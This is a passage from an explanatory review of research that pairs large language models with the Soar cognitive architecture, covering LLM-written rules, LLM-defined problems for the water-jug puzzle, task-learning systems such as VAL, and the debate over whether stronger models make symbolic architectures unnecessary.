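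They didn't use a store because a program that collects knowledge in advance can't foresee everything the agent will need, so the agent would sometimes have to query the LLM anyway. They also expected more relevant answers if the agent could describe its situation and body in the question. Their 2022 prompting study supports this expectation, since partial context helped. But Kirk and colleagues don't report a direct comparison with a store. A store would have had the advantage of using extraction methods that other researchers were already developing.

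Direct extraction requires the agent to phrase the questions, parse the replies and judge whether they are plausible. Having the LLM write code avoids the parsing, but someone has to tailor the process to each architecture. Soar rules run very differently from an ordinary program, so the group thought an LLM would probably need fine-tuning to write them well, and recommended that others try it.

Laird and his colleagues hypothesized that an LLM and a cognitive architecture could "offset the limitations of each". The LLM would supply broad knowledge, and the architecture would supply checking, reasoning and lasting learning. Other groups' experiments with LLM-written rules help test this hypothesis.

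### Rules written by an LLM

Feiyu Zhu and Reid Simmons describe one such system in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*. Their agent is a Python program that borrows ideas from Soar and works in simulated kitchens. When none of its rules fits the situation, it asks GPT-4 for an action and a general rule that would lead to the same choice next time. If the robot is looking for an egg, for example, the rule should be to search the unexplored places where people usually keep whatever object the robot is looking for. The agent checks that each new rule applies to the situation that prompted it. GPT-4 later reviews the rules for each task and edits or removes the poor ones.

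After practicing five kinds of task in one kitchen, the agent had 27 rules. Zhu and Simmons then tested it in a different kitchen, where it had to find objects, slice objects and clear the countertops, with 15 trials of each. They compared it with a version that asked GPT-4 to choose every action. The agent with rules succeeded in all 45 trials. The other version failed one, because it mistook a cup for the mug it was supposed to find.

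The rules made little difference to success but greatly reduced token use. The version without rules used about 103,000 tokens on average to slice an object, while the agent with rules used none. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the rules, so the overall saving depends on how often the agent reuses those rules.

The rules also made the agent repeat an inefficient choice. One rule required it to put each object from the countertop into an empty receptacle, so it looked for a new cabinet every time. The agent needed 7.5 steps on average to clear the countertops, compared with 5.1 for the version that decided case by case and put several things in the same cabinet. Chunking carries a similar risk because it also makes poor choices easy to repeat.

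Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, had LLMs write rules for Soar itself. The task was the water-jug puzzle, in which the solver must measure an exact amount, such as one liter, using unmarked jugs of other sizes. The LLM received a description of the puzzle, reference material on Soar and a complete set of simple hand-written rules as an example. Soar ran the LLM's rules, an LLM given a second prompt reviewed the record of the run and suggested changes, and the cycle repeated.

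Without an example or feedback, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen-Max produced a working set of rules for any of the 100 puzzles. With only the example, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 55 and Qwen-Max on 66. With the full process, Qwen-Max succeeded on 91, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 86. Comparison with the hand-written rules is a more demanding test.

| Puzzles | Solved with hand-written rules | Solved with Gemini 2.5 Flash's rules | Solved with Qwen-Max's rules |
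|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25) | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Medium (25) | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Hard (30) | 14 | 23 | 26 |
| Three jugs (20) | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| All (100) | 84 | 86 | 91 |

The LLMs' rules did slightly worse than the hand-written example the LLMs started from, except on the hard puzzles. On those, an agent using the hand-written rules often wandered until it reached the limit of 500,000 decisions. The LLMs' rules were far more efficient, solving puzzles in an average of 14 to 16 decisions, compared with about 27,000 for the hand-written rules and a theoretical minimum of about 8. Some of the LLMs' rules, for example, had the agent avoid states it had already visited. When Yuan and colleagues removed the prompt for reviewing each run, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the efficiency gain disappeared.

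This is good evidence that an architecture can improve an LLM's output by running it and returning the results to the LLM. Yuan and colleagues showed that Soar helps an LLM write Soar rules, but they didn't test whether Gemini or Qwen could solve the puzzles without Soar. Their results therefore don't show whether an LLM paired with Soar solves problems better than it would alone.

### Having the LLM define the problem

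Laird's group had used the same puzzle a year earlier, and they did make that comparison. STARS relies on a user who knows what a tidy kitchen looks like, but in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) wanted an agent to tackle a problem that nobody had explained to it. A person usually has to write the definition that Soar needs for its search, which covers the possible situations, the available actions and the limits on their order. The group instead had an LLM write it through a sequence of prompts, some of which told it to review and correct earlier answers. The prompts drew on Newell's definition of a problem and on *How to Solve It*, George Polya's book about tackling unfamiliar problems, and none contained instructions specific to water jugs.

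The researchers tried six versions of the puzzle. In one, the solver had to measure six gallons with a nine-gallon pail and a four-*quart* pail. Asked to solve it directly, GPT-4 correctly converted four quarts to one gallon but then treated the pail as holding four gallons. The sequence of prompts recorded the size correctly and produced a definition that Soar could use. In a version with three containers, GPT-4 on its own repeated the well-known two-jug solution from the film *Die Hard with a Vengeance* and missed the shorter solution that the third container allowed. GPT-4 had no trouble with a version disguised as a problem about transferring energy on an alien spaceship.

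The LLM's advice on how to search was mixed. For one puzzle, a few rules of thumb from the LLM cut Soar's search from more than two million decisions to about 15,000. But the LLM also often advised against emptying a container, a step that most of the interesting puzzles require.

The group called the results "strongly but not unequivocally positive". They generally ran each condition once, and a person translated the definitions into Soar by hand and could have fixed small errors without noticing. Still, this is a clear example of an LLM and Soar offsetting each other's weaknesses. The LLM supplied a definition that Soar could not have written, and Soar's search does not lose track of a pail's size halfway through. The size of the benefit depends on how often the LLM makes such slips, and a current model would be unlikely to make either of these.

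### A memory trained on the agent's own life

All these systems use an LLM that has learned from other people's text. *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2023) suggests giving Soar a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, that would learn from the agent's own experience. It would learn to predict the next change in Soar's working memory, whether a perception, a thought or an action, as an LLM learns to predict the next word. The agent could use these predictions to notice that something unusual was happening, or to anticipate what an action would do in a situation it had never met. It would still need episodic memory because, for example, an agent that has made a promise has to remember exactly what it promised.

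The paper is a proposal with no experiments, and much of it discusses obstacles. Working memory is a network of linked symbols, many of which can change at once, whereas standard transformers read a single sequence. Developers normally train transformers in large batches, and a transformer that learned continuously might forget what it had learned earlier. A single agent might also have too little experience to learn from. As a fallback, the group imagined a robot that works for eight hours and then "sleeps", replaying the day from episodic memory to fine-tune the transformer.

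In the proposal, Laird, who is its first author, and his colleagues also wrote that LLMs lacked perception, decision-making, planning and several forms of reasoning, and didn't keep learning throughout their use. An LLM can adapt to examples in its prompt, which is called "in-context learning", but they found it odd to call this learning because nothing in the model changes permanently. Their point about permanence is less dated than their list, since later models can reason at length before answering.

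### Looking for Soar's ideas in LLM agents

By 2025 the group was also studying agents built mainly from LLMs. In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) looked for solutions that recur across older architectures and asked which of them the new agents had reinvented. ReAct, an influential method in which an LLM alternates between writing its thoughts and acting, resembles Soar's cycle of observing, deciding and acting. But ReAct has no separate step in which the agent commits to a choice. The group asked whether adding one would improve ReAct's results, but did not test this.

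They identified two larger gaps. One is reconsideration, which means checking whether an adopted goal still makes sense. A robot that has decided to put a mug in the cupboard should reconsider if the cupboard turns out to be full. The other is knowledge compilation, the general term for what chunking does. Several LLM agents had partial versions of it. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves working skills as code. Reflexion saves notes on its attempts, but these help little with other tasks. ExpeL draws more general lessons, but only in a separate training stage. None of the systems they discuss learned in natural language during ordinary work the way Soar does.

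Developers are still working on this gap. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, describe a design in which one component answers queries using a "playbook", a second evaluates its performance, and a third updates the playbook. This gives an agent lasting memory without retraining the LLM. However, the LLM must still use the playbook to produce each answer, whereas a rule that Soar has learned fires without an LLM.

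CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), a 2023 framework by Theodore Sumers and colleagues, also takes ideas from architectures such as Soar, but it organizes the agent around the LLM. In STARS, Soar decides when to consult the LLM and what to learn from it, whereas in a CoALA agent the LLM makes many of the decisions, using the memories and actions available to it. Liu and colleagues, who include one of CoALA's creators, point out that CoALA doesn't specify how to build such an agent. They suggest copying more specific designs from cognitive science. One example is a planner that uses LLMs to do things such as divide up the task, propose actions and watch for errors. It did well on multi-step puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, with no symbolic architecture checking the LLMs' work.

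### Would a stronger model make the architecture unnecessary?

That planner suggests the main objection to the group's approach, that much of STARS compensates for weaknesses in GPT-3 and the agent's own parser. Given a list of the objects in view and the robot's abilities, a stronger LLM might correct its own answer from "cabinet" to "cupboard" to match what is in this kitchen.

The evidence from parsing supports the objection. In *VAL*, a person teaches the agent a task, as with Rosie, and a symbolic program stores it as a hierarchy of steps. But GPT handles the language, splitting each instruction into steps and matching them to actions already in the program. Lane Lawley and Christopher MacLellan, who built the system, asked 12 people to teach it to make onion soup in a video game, and nine taught it the whole task. Users approved 82% of GPT-3.5's matches and 97% of GPT-4's, so a better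 model removed most of the errors in this step. However, all the participants were experienced programmers, and many found it tedious to keep confirming GPT's choices. Lawley and MacLellan had earlier found, in *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks From Dialog With GPT* (2023), that a system with GPT as its front end handled much more varied language than a similar one with a conventional parser.

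LLMs can do some of the checking too, although Wray and colleagues warned in 2025 that an LLM's judgment of its own answer may be as unreliable as the answer. VAL includes a check in which GPT turns a chosen action back into a sentence and judges whether it means the same as the user's instruction. Measured against the users' decisions, this check would have accepted only 1% of the wrong matches, but it would also have rejected 21% of the right ones. An LLM can evidently judge some narrow questions about meaning well, though it can't tell from the words alone whether there is a cupboard in the room.

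The group bases its reply to the objection on facts that no fixed model contains, however capable it is, such as the present state of the kitchen, this user's preferences or what the agent learned yesterday. When VAL's developers tested the LLM directly on their game, it lacked this kind of information about the kitchen and suggested washing a knife, which is sensible in a real kitchen but impossible in the game.

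This reply is right about the model, but an agent can get the missing information without a cognitive architecture. SayCan combines an LLM's ranking of possible actions with a learned estimate of whether the robot can carry out each one in its current situation. TidyBot uses an LLM to infer general rules for where a person keeps things from a few examples. An LLM agent can also ask the user a question and save the answer. The reply therefore shows that an LLM needs perception, a user and a lasting memory, but not that Soar has to provide them.

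The case for Soar itself depends more on how it learns, because chunking reduces the agent's need to query the language model again and produces rules that a person can inspect. An LLM agent that saves its skills as code gets many of the same benefits, but its developers have to design how it decides what to save and when to use it. Soar's chunking handles both decisions as part of the architecture. This advantage is smaller for an agent that rarely repeats a task.
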